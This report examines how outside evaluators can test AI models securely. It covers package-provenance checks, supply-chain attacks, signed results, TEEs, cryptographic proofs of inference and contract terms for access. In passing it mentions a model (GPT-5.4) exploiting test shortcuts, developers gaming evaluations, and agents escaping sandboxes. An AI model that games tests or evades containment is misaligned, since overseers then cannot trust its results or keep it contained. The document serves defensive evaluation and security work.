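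Some software checks only whether a package has provenance, and this attacker could easily pass that check. Since November 2025, pnpm, which installs JavaScript packages, has had an optional setting that refuses any version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen publishing credentials and involved 41 malicious releases. The pnpm rule would have flagged 17 of those releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it with the access they had, in most cases by attaching provenance from their own repositories.

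A check can also be too strict. One that requires the signer's full identity to stay the same raises an alarm whenever a project signs from a new tag, which many projects do for every release. Santos-Grueiro found that this check raised an alarm for 75.8% of the packages that had at least two such signed releases. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 13.9%. Verifiers could require a particular repository and workflow file but accept any tag.

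Even the commit named in an attestation can be wrong for innocent reasons. Some projects' release workflows commit a change to the version number and then publish the result, so the attestation may name the commit that started the workflow instead of the one that was packaged. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found this kind of mismatch when they tried to rebuild published packages. The auditor in the example should therefore ask the evaluator about an unexpected commit before concluding that someone has tampered with the image.

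### LiteLLM: malicious packages without provenance

The LiteLLM attacker apparently uploaded the malicious packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's build. A rule that every package must have an attestation from the official build would have blocked them. But Santos-Grueiro found that the project had published no attestations before the attack, so the rule would also have blocked every earlier version of LiteLLM, and the lack of an attestation on the malicious versions wouldn't have stood out.

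LiteLLM has since adopted trusted publishing, according to PyPI's incident report on the attack (2026). The project registers a particular CI workflow with PyPI, and that workflow gets a short-lived token for each release, so the project doesn't need to store a permanent one. The workflow can also attach an attestation to the package. But a missing attestation was still a poor warning sign in the 90 days after the attack, when a rule like pnpm's would have flagged 56 legitimate LiteLLM releases that lacked one.

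Users could have compared the packages with the public source code, which was clean. LiteLLM later did this for 20 earlier releases on PyPI, and all of them matched. But few users could have done it in time. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the two and a half hours before it quarantined them (LiteLLM gives this period as 40 minutes). PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetch the newest version, so a useful check would have to run automatically too.

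Trusted publishing might have helped more by removing the stored token than by providing attestations. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that LiteLLM kept permanent publishing credentials in a CI environment shared by all its jobs, including the Trivy scan. With trusted publishing, the compromised scanner would have had no permanent PyPI token to steal, even if no user ever checked an attestation.

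### Ultralytics and TanStack: malicious packages with valid provenance

In December 2024, attackers used both routes against Ultralytics, a Python project for image recognition. They first tampered with its build cache, which stores files from one build to speed up later ones, and the project's own workflow then built and published two malicious versions with valid attestations. The attackers later used an old PyPI token, which the project had never cancelled, to upload two more versions without attestations.

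An auditor who required provenance would have accepted the first pair and rejected the second. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attestations did help investigators by showing that the first pair had come through the project's own workflow. Investigators therefore knew to look for malicious code in the source or the build instead of a stolen token.

A much larger attack hit TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, on 11 May 2026, when an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The attacker first proposed a code change, which ran in a workflow with the same type of risky setting as the SpotBugs and Trivy workflows. This let the attacker put malicious files in a cache that the real release workflow later used. The malicious code then took the release workflow's temporary identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish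 packages.

These packages would have passed all five of the auditor's checks. Debian's *CVE-2026-45321*, a copy of the official vulnerability record, notes that the attacker used the project's legitimate publishing identity without modifying the publishing workflow. According to SLSA (2026), the attestations were valid and named the correct builder, repository and workflow.

Several reports said that the malicious packages had Build L3 provenance. The SLSA project disputes this, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2. An L3 service must prevent one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, and must prevent build steps from accessing the signing identity. Either protection would have stopped this attack as it was carried out.

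L3 would still have left the risky workflow setting in place, and an attacker might have used it to steal other credentials. On GitHub, a project currently reaches L3 by running its build in a shared workflow, so its users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

An alert for failed workflow runs that publish packages might have caught the attack sooner than any check of the attestations. The malware broke TanStack's tests, so both workflow runs that published the packages failed. A failed run shouldn't publish anything, but nobody was monitoring for this. Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). By then the malware was spreading, and it eventually reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral.

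Attacks through a project's own release process seem to be a small share of the total. Santos-Grueiro examined every npm malware advisory from April 2023 to September 2026 and counted 4,229 malicious versions of established packages. Attackers published 119 of these, about 3%, through the project's own trusted publisher. TanStack probably accounts for most of the 119. But only 17.5% of the attacked packages had any provenance or trusted publisher before the attack, so most attackers didn't need to hijack a build. If more projects adopt provenance, more attackers may try to hijack builds.

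### Rebuilding the package independently

Someone who doesn't trust the original build can repeat it on a clean machine and compare the results. A package from a poisoned cache wouldn't match a clean rebuild, so this method could have exposed the TanStack attack. But it only works well if untampered packages usually match their rebuilds.

Solarin and colleagues tried it on 34,005 packages from four registries, using only public information and no human help. They counted a package as matching if any differences were in details that don't affect how it runs, such as timestamps or documentation. The table shows their results for packages without provenance. The last column is the product of the other two.

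| Registry | Rebuild completed | Matched, if completed | Matched overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

These figures leave out packages with no link to a public repository, so the rates for whole registries would be lower. Nearly half of the completed npm rebuilds didn't match, and hardly any of those packages can have been malicious, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack. Python packages that include compiled code matched much less often than others, which is a problem for AI evaluators because many machine-learning libraries include compiled code.

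Provenance did surprisingly little to make rebuilt packages match. Packages with attestations matched more often, but mainly because the projects that publish them also tend to have tidier builds. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the information in their attestations, using it raised the share that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points. An attestation identifies the source but often omits the exact build tool versions, and differences in those versions were the most common cause of mismatches.

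An evaluator has an advantage here because it controls its own test program. It can record the version of every build tool, confirm that two clean builds give the same result, and publish the build instructions. An auditor could then treat a mismatch as a serious warning.

### What provenance does about a moved tag

A build attestation describes a finished file, such as a package or container image. It does not protect workflows that fetch an action's code by tag without checking an attestation, as those in the tj-actions and Trivy attacks did.

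SLSA's source track addresses tags more directly, by requiring projects to configure their code-hosting service so that nobody can move or delete a tag. The service must also record how each tag came to point to its commit. An attacker with enough control over a project might still turn the protection off. The record should then show a gap, but a workflow that names only the tag would run the new code without checking the record.

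Tags can also mislead someone who does check provenance. Suppose an attacker moves the tag "v2.1" to a malicious commit in the same repository and has the official workflow build it. The attestation would correctly list the repository, the workflow and the tag. An auditor who had recorded only "v2.1" would accept the image, while one who had recorded the original commit's hash would reject it. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images and similarly recommends fetching the public key used to verify them from a fixed commit. Fetching the key by tag is easier, but then the check relies on the rules that protect the tag.

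### Who publishes provenance and who checks it

Estimates of how many projects publish provenance differ widely because they count different things.

| Source | What it counted | Share with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Solarin and colleagues | Packages in each of four registries | 2.0 to 6.6% |
| PyPI (2025) | Files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| Santos-Grueiro | Randomly chosen npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% |
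| Santos-Grueiro | Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% |

Registries contain many abandoned packages, which lowers the first figure. Popular, active projects adopt provenance much more often, so an evaluator that uses well-known tools will find it at a higher rate than the first row shows, but still can't require it for everything it installs.

There is less evidence about how often people check signatures. All 18 practitioners in the 2024 interview study said they or their organisations signed their final products, but only three reported verifying signatures on other people's software. One interviewee said of the team's own code, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen." Many of the 18 worked on software supply-chain security, so the typical company probably checks even less.

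False alarms are one obstacle. Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of 1,000 popular npm packages with pnpm's rule turned on, and 16 installations failed. A single security fix to semver, a package that many others depend on, caused 14 of the failures. A maintainer had published the fix by hand in 2023 without provenance, so the rule treated it as a possible takeover and blocked it. Of the 4,516 public repositories that Santos-Grueiro found using the rule, 37.1% had made exceptions to it. Some exempted whole packages, so the rule would not block a malicious version of them.

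Waiting before installing new releases may be more effective than checking provenance. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, a strict rule against installing anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, compared with 17 for the provenance rule. The provenance rule would have caught the other five, so the two rules together would have kept out all 41.

The number of attestations is another obstacle, since a test program may depend on hundreds of packages. SLSA addresses this by letting a trusted organisation check the attestations and sign a single statement of the result, called a verification summary. Small evaluators could share the cost of such a service, but it would be an attractive target because anyone who took it over could approve malicious software for all of them.

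### Signed models and signed test results

The same methods work for models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which also hosts the SLSA project, has published a format for signing them. A large model often consists of many files, so the signing program computes a hash for each one and signs the complete list of hashes. If OpenAI signed its models this way, someone who downloaded the fake OpenAI repository from Hugging Face could have noticed the missing signature, but only if they knew that OpenAI normally signs its models and checked for it.

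A developer's signature doesn't cover files that someone else makes from the model. Hugging Face's conversion service turned pickle files into safetensors files, which the original signature wouldn't match. The service could have signed its own statement linking the old file's hash to the new one's. But an attacker who took over the service might have been able to sign such a statement too, much as the TanStack attacker obtained valid provenance.

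Signed statements can also tie a test result to what the evaluator tested. The in-toto framework, on which SLSA's attestations are based, has a published format for test results. The format identifies the tested item by its hash, describes the test's configuration, and records which tests passed and failed. It was designed for ordinary software, but an evaluator could identify the model by its hash and include the hashes of the test program and task set in the configuration.

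If an evaluator tested one checkpoint and the developer released a later one, the hashes would differ, so readers could see that the published result belongs to another model. If someone quietly removed ten difficult tasks, the hash of the task set would change.

Most outside evaluators don't have the weights, so they would have to accept the developer's hash of them. Even a correct hash wouldn't prove that the developer's servers ran that model during the test; hardware attestation is meant to prove that. If an intruder alters the scorer before the test, the evaluator will unknowingly sign a false result.

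Signing can reveal confidential information. Sigstore's public service records each signature and the signer's identity in a log that anyone can search. An evaluator that used this service to sign work on an unreleased model might disclose that the work existed, for example through a repository name. It could avoid this by using its own key or a private log, though outsiders would then have less evidence that the record was complete.

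These records also do not protect keys or weights from theft. The thief who took METR's key did not need to alter any software, so a signature check would not have revealed the theft. Stolen weights would also pass the check, because an exact copy has the same hashes as the original.

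## Technical ways to let auditors test a model without releasing it

Stolen weights still pass every signature check, so the most reliable way to stop an evaluator from leaking the weights is not to give the evaluator a copy. An outsider can still test the model in at least five ways, one of which uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's operator.

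| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What the auditor can see | What could leak | What someone has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted API | The developer | Replies, and any internals the developer chooses to return | Replies, test questions and keys | The developer, to run the right model and not keep the questions |
| Developer runs the auditor's code | The developer | Results the developer approves | The test's code and questions, or secrets hidden in the results | The developer, to run the code honestly |
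| Work on the developer's premises or machines | The developer | Potentially everything, including internal documents | Whatever the auditor remembers or takes away | The auditor's staff, and the developer, to show all the relevant evidence |
| TEE | The developer, with an encrypted copy sent to the TEE | Agreed results | Both sides' secrets, if the protection fails | The hardware's maker and the software in the TEE |
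| Cryptographic proof | The developer | Replies, with proof of which model wrote them | Replies and test questions | The mathematics and the software that checks it |

### Secrets on both sides

Developers hide their weights from evaluators, but evaluators may also need to hide their questions from developers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this conflict using sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap:

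P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

The problem is mutual when what the evaluator wants to hide (P_E) also overlaps with what the model's owner needs to know (R_M). For example, an evaluator may need to see activations that the owner wants to hide. The owner doesn't need to see the test questions, but it needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. The easiest way to check is to monitor the evaluator's requests, which contain the questions.

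Leaked questions can contaminate later tests, and some, such as those about cyberattacks, may contain dangerous or classified information. Knowing the scoring method can also help a developer raise its score without making the model safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised official emissions tests from clues such as steering wheel position and behaved differently during them. An AI developer wouldn't need such clues, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system being tested.

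A developer's promise not to store the test questions may not be enough, since evaluators have no obvious way to check it. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and did not send their fully private set to the company's API.

Letting developers see more of the tests could improve audits. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information. This seems right for most tests, because a developer doesn't need to see the questions to explain beforehand how to get the best performance from its model.

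A neutral intermediary could have access to both the developer's model and the evaluator's test questions, and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer and the evaluator would have to agree on an intermediary they both trust, and a thief who broke into its systems could get both the model and the questions.

### Restricted APIs and code the developer runs

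A restricted API runs a fixed set of operations on the developer's server and returns only certain results. Some of the operations can be white-box. For example, an evaluator might ask how strongly one layer of the model responds to 1,000 false statements and receive only the average. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator run any process on a model indirectly, without copying its parameters. Most restricted APIs would allow much less, because each new operation gives an attacker another possible way to reconstruct part of the model.

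The evaluator also has to trust the developer about which model is answering. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would prevent accidental mix-ups between versions, but a dishonest developer could still attach a version's identifier to a different model.

A more flexible option is for the evaluator to write its own code and send it to the developer to run. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with the research group EleutherAI, which acted as the developer. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a search of a private training dataset for three relatively harmless biological agents, used as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The evaluator received fake data with the same structure as the real data and used it to write and test a search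 program. EleutherAI could then read the program and either ask for changes or run it on the real data. EleutherAI checked the results before releasing a summary.

The search flagged roughly 60 of more than 200,000 documents. For *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium, 79% of the flagged documents were relevant, and the search found 79% of all the relevant documents. For the respiratory virus RSV, only 11% of the flagged documents were relevant, and the search found 60% of all the relevant documents. An evaluator who saw only the number of matches could have greatly overestimated how much of the data concerned RSV. OpenMined recommends that evaluators first measure a method's accuracy on other data.

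Developers can protect themselves from malicious programs by reading the evaluator's code before running it, but this also reveals the test to them. The evaluator also can't tell whether the developer ran the approved code on the promised data, which OpenMined lists as a problem for future work. The pilot involved only training data, so it doesn't show that the method would work for gradients or activations.

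### METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An auditor who works at the developer's offices or on its machines can follow up unexpected findings without asking for a new API feature each time. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". METR's work in 2026 suggests that some on-site reviews are feasible, although METR mostly investigated company data and systems rather than running white-box tests of weights.

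In March, METR (2026) described an exercise in which one of its researchers spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. Anthropic gave the researcher substantial access to the systems and made staff available to answer questions. Anthropic received the full report, while some METR staff received only a redacted version. METR later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI.

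Access to documents can also help auditors. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic shared five passages it had removed from the public version and a draft of its own internal review. It also answered more than two dozen questions.

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to stay two days but spent six, because the data behind their earlier drafts had limitations and OpenAI invited them back twice to see more data and run more experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The return visits show why auditors need to be able to ask for more access. If the investigation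 had ended after two days, the investigators might have had to rely on a misleading sample.

METR's longest visit was to Anthropic, where it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

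Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and to say whether its findings depended significantly on it. METR reports that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

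METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public under these terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report. In it, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't check most of the evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

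On-site work protects the weights only if the auditor's account can't copy them. Charnock and colleagues list precautions used in other industries, such as escorts, staff screening, document-reading rooms and a ban on wireless connections for outsiders' devices. Knowledge is harder to contain, because an evaluator who works with several developers might unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

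### Testing a model inside a TEE

A TEE could let a developer and an evaluator work together without either seeing the other's secrets. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test that works as follows:

1. The TEE loads software that both sides have been able to inspect, and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The private key stays inside.
2. The chip signs a report containing the public key and hashes of the software it has loaded. This is the hardware attestation.
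3. The developer and the auditor each check that the hashes match the software they inspected, and that the signature comes from genuine hardware.
4. The developer uses the public key to encrypt the model, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions. Both send their encrypted files to the TEE.
5. The TEE decrypts the files, computes their hashes, and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the software around it.
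6. The TEE releases one overall result. The chip signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.

The signed report has to include the public key. Otherwise, the machine's operator could show the developer a genuine report, supply a different key and decrypt the weights.

The same method could later show customers that they are using the model the auditor tested. The developer would serve the model from a TEE that runs it only if its hash matches the one in the log, and each reply would come with a signed statement. This would make it much harder for a developer to give the auditor a better-behaved model than its customers get.

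Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They had to store each parameter in about 4 bits to save memory and run the model on CPUs instead of GPUs. The table compares the prototype with two setups that had no TEE. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
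|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit model on CPUs, in a TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| 4-bit model on CPUs, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| 16-bit model on a GPU, no TEE | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The TEE itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the extra cost came from using CPUs instead of a GPU. The paper gives the total as 21.7 times the GPU cost, but that figure matches the CPU setup without a TEE. Based on the prices in the table, the setup with a TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

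At these rates, a 5-million-token test would cost $290 and take one machine a month, compared with $6 and seven hours on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with TEE features to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they didn't build one. They also noted in 2025 that these features did not work across several GPUs, and a frontier model would need several. The prototype shows that the procedure works, but not that it is practical for the models evaluators most want to test.

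Andrew Trask of OpenMined led another pilot, which ran a benchmark in a TEE. It hid the weights from the evaluator but revealed the model's architecture, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. All the parties also had to be online at the same time, which could be awkward for an evaluation that takes weeks.

Companies have published similar designs for protecting customers' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices on the company's servers, lets outsiders inspect the server software and is meant to keep users' requests hidden from Apple. Schnabl and colleagues compare the openness of their design to that of Apple's. Apple's system solves only half of an evaluator's problem, because Apple runs its own model on its own servers and doesn't need to hide the model from the server operator.

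### What can leave a TEE

If a test can output only one score, malicious test code could steal much less than it could through a written report. A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each contains 32 billion bits, so even a thousand such tests could reveal only a tiny part of the weights.

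But an evaluator often needs more than a score. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, for example, people discovered that the model had exploited shortcuts only by reading the transcripts. The two sides could agree to release a random sample of transcripts, but these would reveal some of the questions to the developer if it could read them. Or another model inside the TEE could check for cheating and report only how often it found any, but the evaluator would have to trust that model's judgement.

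Agent tests are harder to run in a trusted execution environment (TEE) than multiple-choice tests, because agents need tools and sometimes a network connection. Each connection gives data another way out. An agent that escaped its sandbox might also end up inside the TEE with the weights, where the evaluator could not see what it was doing.

### When someone can touch the machine

Schnabl and colleagues assume that encrypting a machine's memory protects it from an attacker with physical access. Research from 2025 casts doubt on this for some chips. The BadRAM attack, which Schnabl and colleagues cite, showed that someone who tampered with a server's memory modules could get around AMD's protection. AMD responded with a firmware update.

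Later in 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail used inexpensive devices attached to a server's memory to defeat protections from Intel and AMD. TEE.fail also recovered keys used for attestation. A thief with such a key could make a fake TEE look genuine, and a developer that trusted the fake attestation would send its weights to the thief. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these products to withstand such physical attacks.

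That is a reasonable limit for a company renting servers from a large cloud provider, which has guards and little interest in attacking its customers. The limit matters more in an audit, where the two sides may distrust each other. If the developer hosts the machine, its staff have physical access and a possible motive to read the questions or forge a good result. If the evaluator hosts it, a dishonest employee could try to take the weights. A data centre run by a third company is safer because an attacker would have to get that company's help or break in.

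In the prototype, Amazon both supplied the TEE and ran the data centre, so neither role provided an independent check on the other. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on TEEs from several makers, which makes the result more trustworthy but puts the secrets at greater risk. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of defeating each of three TEEs. Forging a result that all three agree on would require defeating all of them, which has a probability of 0.05³, or about 0.01%. Stealing the weights would require defeating at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

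### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust a chip's maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, c, which works rather like a hash: it fixes the weights, W, without revealing them. When the evaluator sends a prompt x and receives a reply y, the developer also sends a proof of this statement:

There are weights W that match c, and running the model with W on x gives y.

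A **zero-knowledge proof** is a proof that reveals nothing about W except that the statement is true. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the proof also has to cover how the developer picked the random numbers. Otherwise, the developer could generate many replies and send only the most harmless one.

Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two n-by-n matrices, A and B, gives C. A checker can choose a random list of numbers, r, and test whether A(Br) = Cr. This takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the usual way of computing AB. If n is 8,192, the check needs about 2,700 times fewer multiplications, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail. The checker has to see the matrices in this simple version, but zero-knowledge proofs use more complicated random checks that keep the weights hidden.

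Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, though checking it may take little. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues proved test results for several kinds of model, the most advanced being small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models). *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than normal use of a language model, and infeasible for large models.

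This changed in November 2026, when Anthropic and outside researchers released FlashProve. A provider can use it to commit to a model and then prove that each reply came from that model (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it worked on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. The table compares FlashProve with the earlier system zkLLM, using measurements from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

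| System | Model size | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |

Maverick is a "mixture of experts" (MoE) model, which uses only some of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Proofs for a model that used all of them would probably take longer. Even so, model size is no longer as clear a barrier as it seemed at the start of the year.

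At 110 tokens per second, one GPU would take about ten and a half days to prove a test with 100,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each. The evaluator could save most of this time by asking for proofs of only some replies. The developer would first send all 100,000, so that it couldn't change them later, and the evaluator would then choose 300 at random. Proving those would take about 45 minutes. This sample would very probably expose a developer that had used a different model for even 1% of the replies.

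*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that needs less computation because it checks only the values along a path through the network. Committing to the whole calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the proof takes about 12. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes. The method also relies on an assumption about how neural networks behave instead of the usual cryptographic assumptions, so its guarantee is weaker.

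A proof of this kind shows which model answered, but not whether that model is safe or whether customers will get the same one. Customers could check that they are getting the same model if the developer published the commitment and offered them proofs too. The developer also still sees the questions, because it has to run the model on them. Bucknall and colleagues note that South and colleagues' method assumes the developer can see the whole audit. An evaluator with secret questions therefore can't use a proof in place of a TEE.

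### Matching the arrangements to the risks

| Arrangement | Credential theft | Extraction | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted API | A thief can use a stolen key until someone cancels it | The weights stay with the developer, but distillation is possible and some internals may leak | The developer could substitute another model |
| Developer runs the auditor's code | The auditor needs no model key | Low risk if the developer limits the results | The developer could change the code, the data or the results |
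| Work on the developer's premises or machines | Low risk if accounts work only on supervised machines | An insider could take confidential information, or weights if the account can read them | The developer could withhold evidence, and an auditor with write access could change the model |
| TEE | The auditor needs no model key, but the chip's attestation key becomes a target | The weights are safe only while the hardware and software protections hold | Altering the test or result would be difficult without defeating the TEE |
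| Cryptographic proof | The same as for a restricted API | The same as for a restricted API | The auditor can detect a substituted model, but not a faulty scorer unless the proof covers scoring |

An evaluator can combine these arrangements. For a benchmark with secret questions, a TEE protects both sides best, if the model fits inside it. For most tests of an agent's abilities, a restricted API is more practical. Adding proofs for a sample of replies would make it harder for the developer to substitute another model.

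Some tests need direct access to a model's internals, because replies and scores don't contain the necessary information. Tlaie and Farrell describe several. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features that are easier to interpret, such as a particular topic. Steering alters the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes. Circuit analysis traces which parts of the network produce a behaviour. Gradient analysis can help find inputs that trigger a backdoor. Charnock and colleagues add fine-tuning with a custom loss function, in which the evaluator chooses both the training examples and the measure of error that the training reduces.

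A restricted API could support some of this work, such as steering with a fixed set of changes or using a sparse autoencoder the developer has already trained. Circuit analysis is harder to offer this way because researchers often don't know which part of the network to examine next until they see the last result. For such open-ended work, the most practical choice is probably a supervised account on the developer's own machines.

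## Terms of access: contracts, law and security as a reason to refuse

A supervised account on the developer's machines can keep the weights safe, but few laws require the developer to offer one. A contract usually sets what an evaluator may see, and a developer that wants to limit access can cite security.

### Arguments for and against deep access

Developers argue that an evaluator with deep access may see some of their most valuable secrets, including a model's architecture, training data and weights, and they doubt that outsiders can protect them. In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum said few organisations could carry out assessments that were rigorous, secure and suited to their purpose. It added that outsiders may be unable to repeat some tests because the developer can't securely share the systems involved.

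Events since then partly support the developers. METR lost a key, Braintrust exposed its customers' keys, and Irregular accidentally connected a test to the internet, but none of these incidents exposed a closed model's weights. LLaMA's weights did leak, after Meta let approved researchers download them. A developer can avoid that kind of leak by keeping the weights on its own servers. So the value of the weights is a good reason not to hand out copies, but a weaker reason to stop outsiders from examining them under supervision.

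Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who test only a model's outputs miss problems. One reason, as Hurel and colleagues summarise it, is that an auditor who doesn't know how a model was designed may misidentify the cause of its behaviour. For example, an auditor might see a model refuse every question about weapons and credit its training, when a separate filter had blocked the questions and anyone who got round it would get answers. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see the model's internals and information about how the company built it, and argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the risk of leaks low.

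A developer could reply that safeguards work only if people run them properly, and that even Irregular, a specialist security company, misconfigured a test environment. There is also little experience to judge by, since outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on a closed model by January 2026.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn that badly managed access can leak dangerous information, while overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't tell a developer how much access to give. A cautious developer might delay a test because nobody can recall leaked weights, whereas an evaluator can run a postponed test later. That is a good reason to wait while the model stays inside the company, but a bad one if the company releases the model in the meantime, because the test might have found a reason not to release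 it.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose audits based on deep, secure access to information that companies don't publish. They treat security as a condition of access, so a developer with a security concern would have to find a safe way to run the audit. However, as they acknowledge, there is no agreed minimum level of access. A developer can therefore offer very little and still call it adequate.

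### When security is an excuse

Outsiders can't easily check a refusal on security grounds, because they don't know how well the developer protects its model or what an attacker could do with the access. They can learn something by comparing companies. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found some major AI companies fairly open to outside testing while others gave almost no access to unreleased models. Companies with similar models presumably face similar thieves, so security probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A company with weak defences may have a better reason to refuse, but it would also need an outside audit more.

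An evaluator can test a developer's security grounds for refusing access by asking which arrangement would remove the risk. A developer that fears the theft of its weights should be willing to run the evaluator's white-box tools on its own servers. If it refuses that too, it needs another reason. It may have too few engineers to build the interface, for example, but that is a staffing problem rather than a security one.

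Strict security requirements can also be too expensive for small evaluators and could drive them out, including some of the most independent ones. If a developer's requirements cost any evaluator $300,000 a year to meet, they would take up 15% of a non-profit's $2 million annual budget, but 1.5% of a firm's $20 million budget.

Giving small evaluators less to protect would be better than holding them to lower security standards, because a stolen key to an unreleased model is equally dangerous whatever its owner's budget. A developer could lend them locked-down laptops, or let them work on its premises so that no key or transcript leaves the building. Both options cost the developer money and make the evaluator more dependent on the company it is judging. Public funding for evaluators' security would avoid this added dependence.

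### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. According to Hurel and colleagues, its signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards.

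The Code doesn't define appropriate access, so a signatory could argue that black-box access is enough for a particular model. Under the Code, signatories also commit to protecting their models against theft, and outside evaluators should have suitable information security. A developer could cite those provisions to justify limiting access, and an evaluator could respond that signatories have promised sufficient access.

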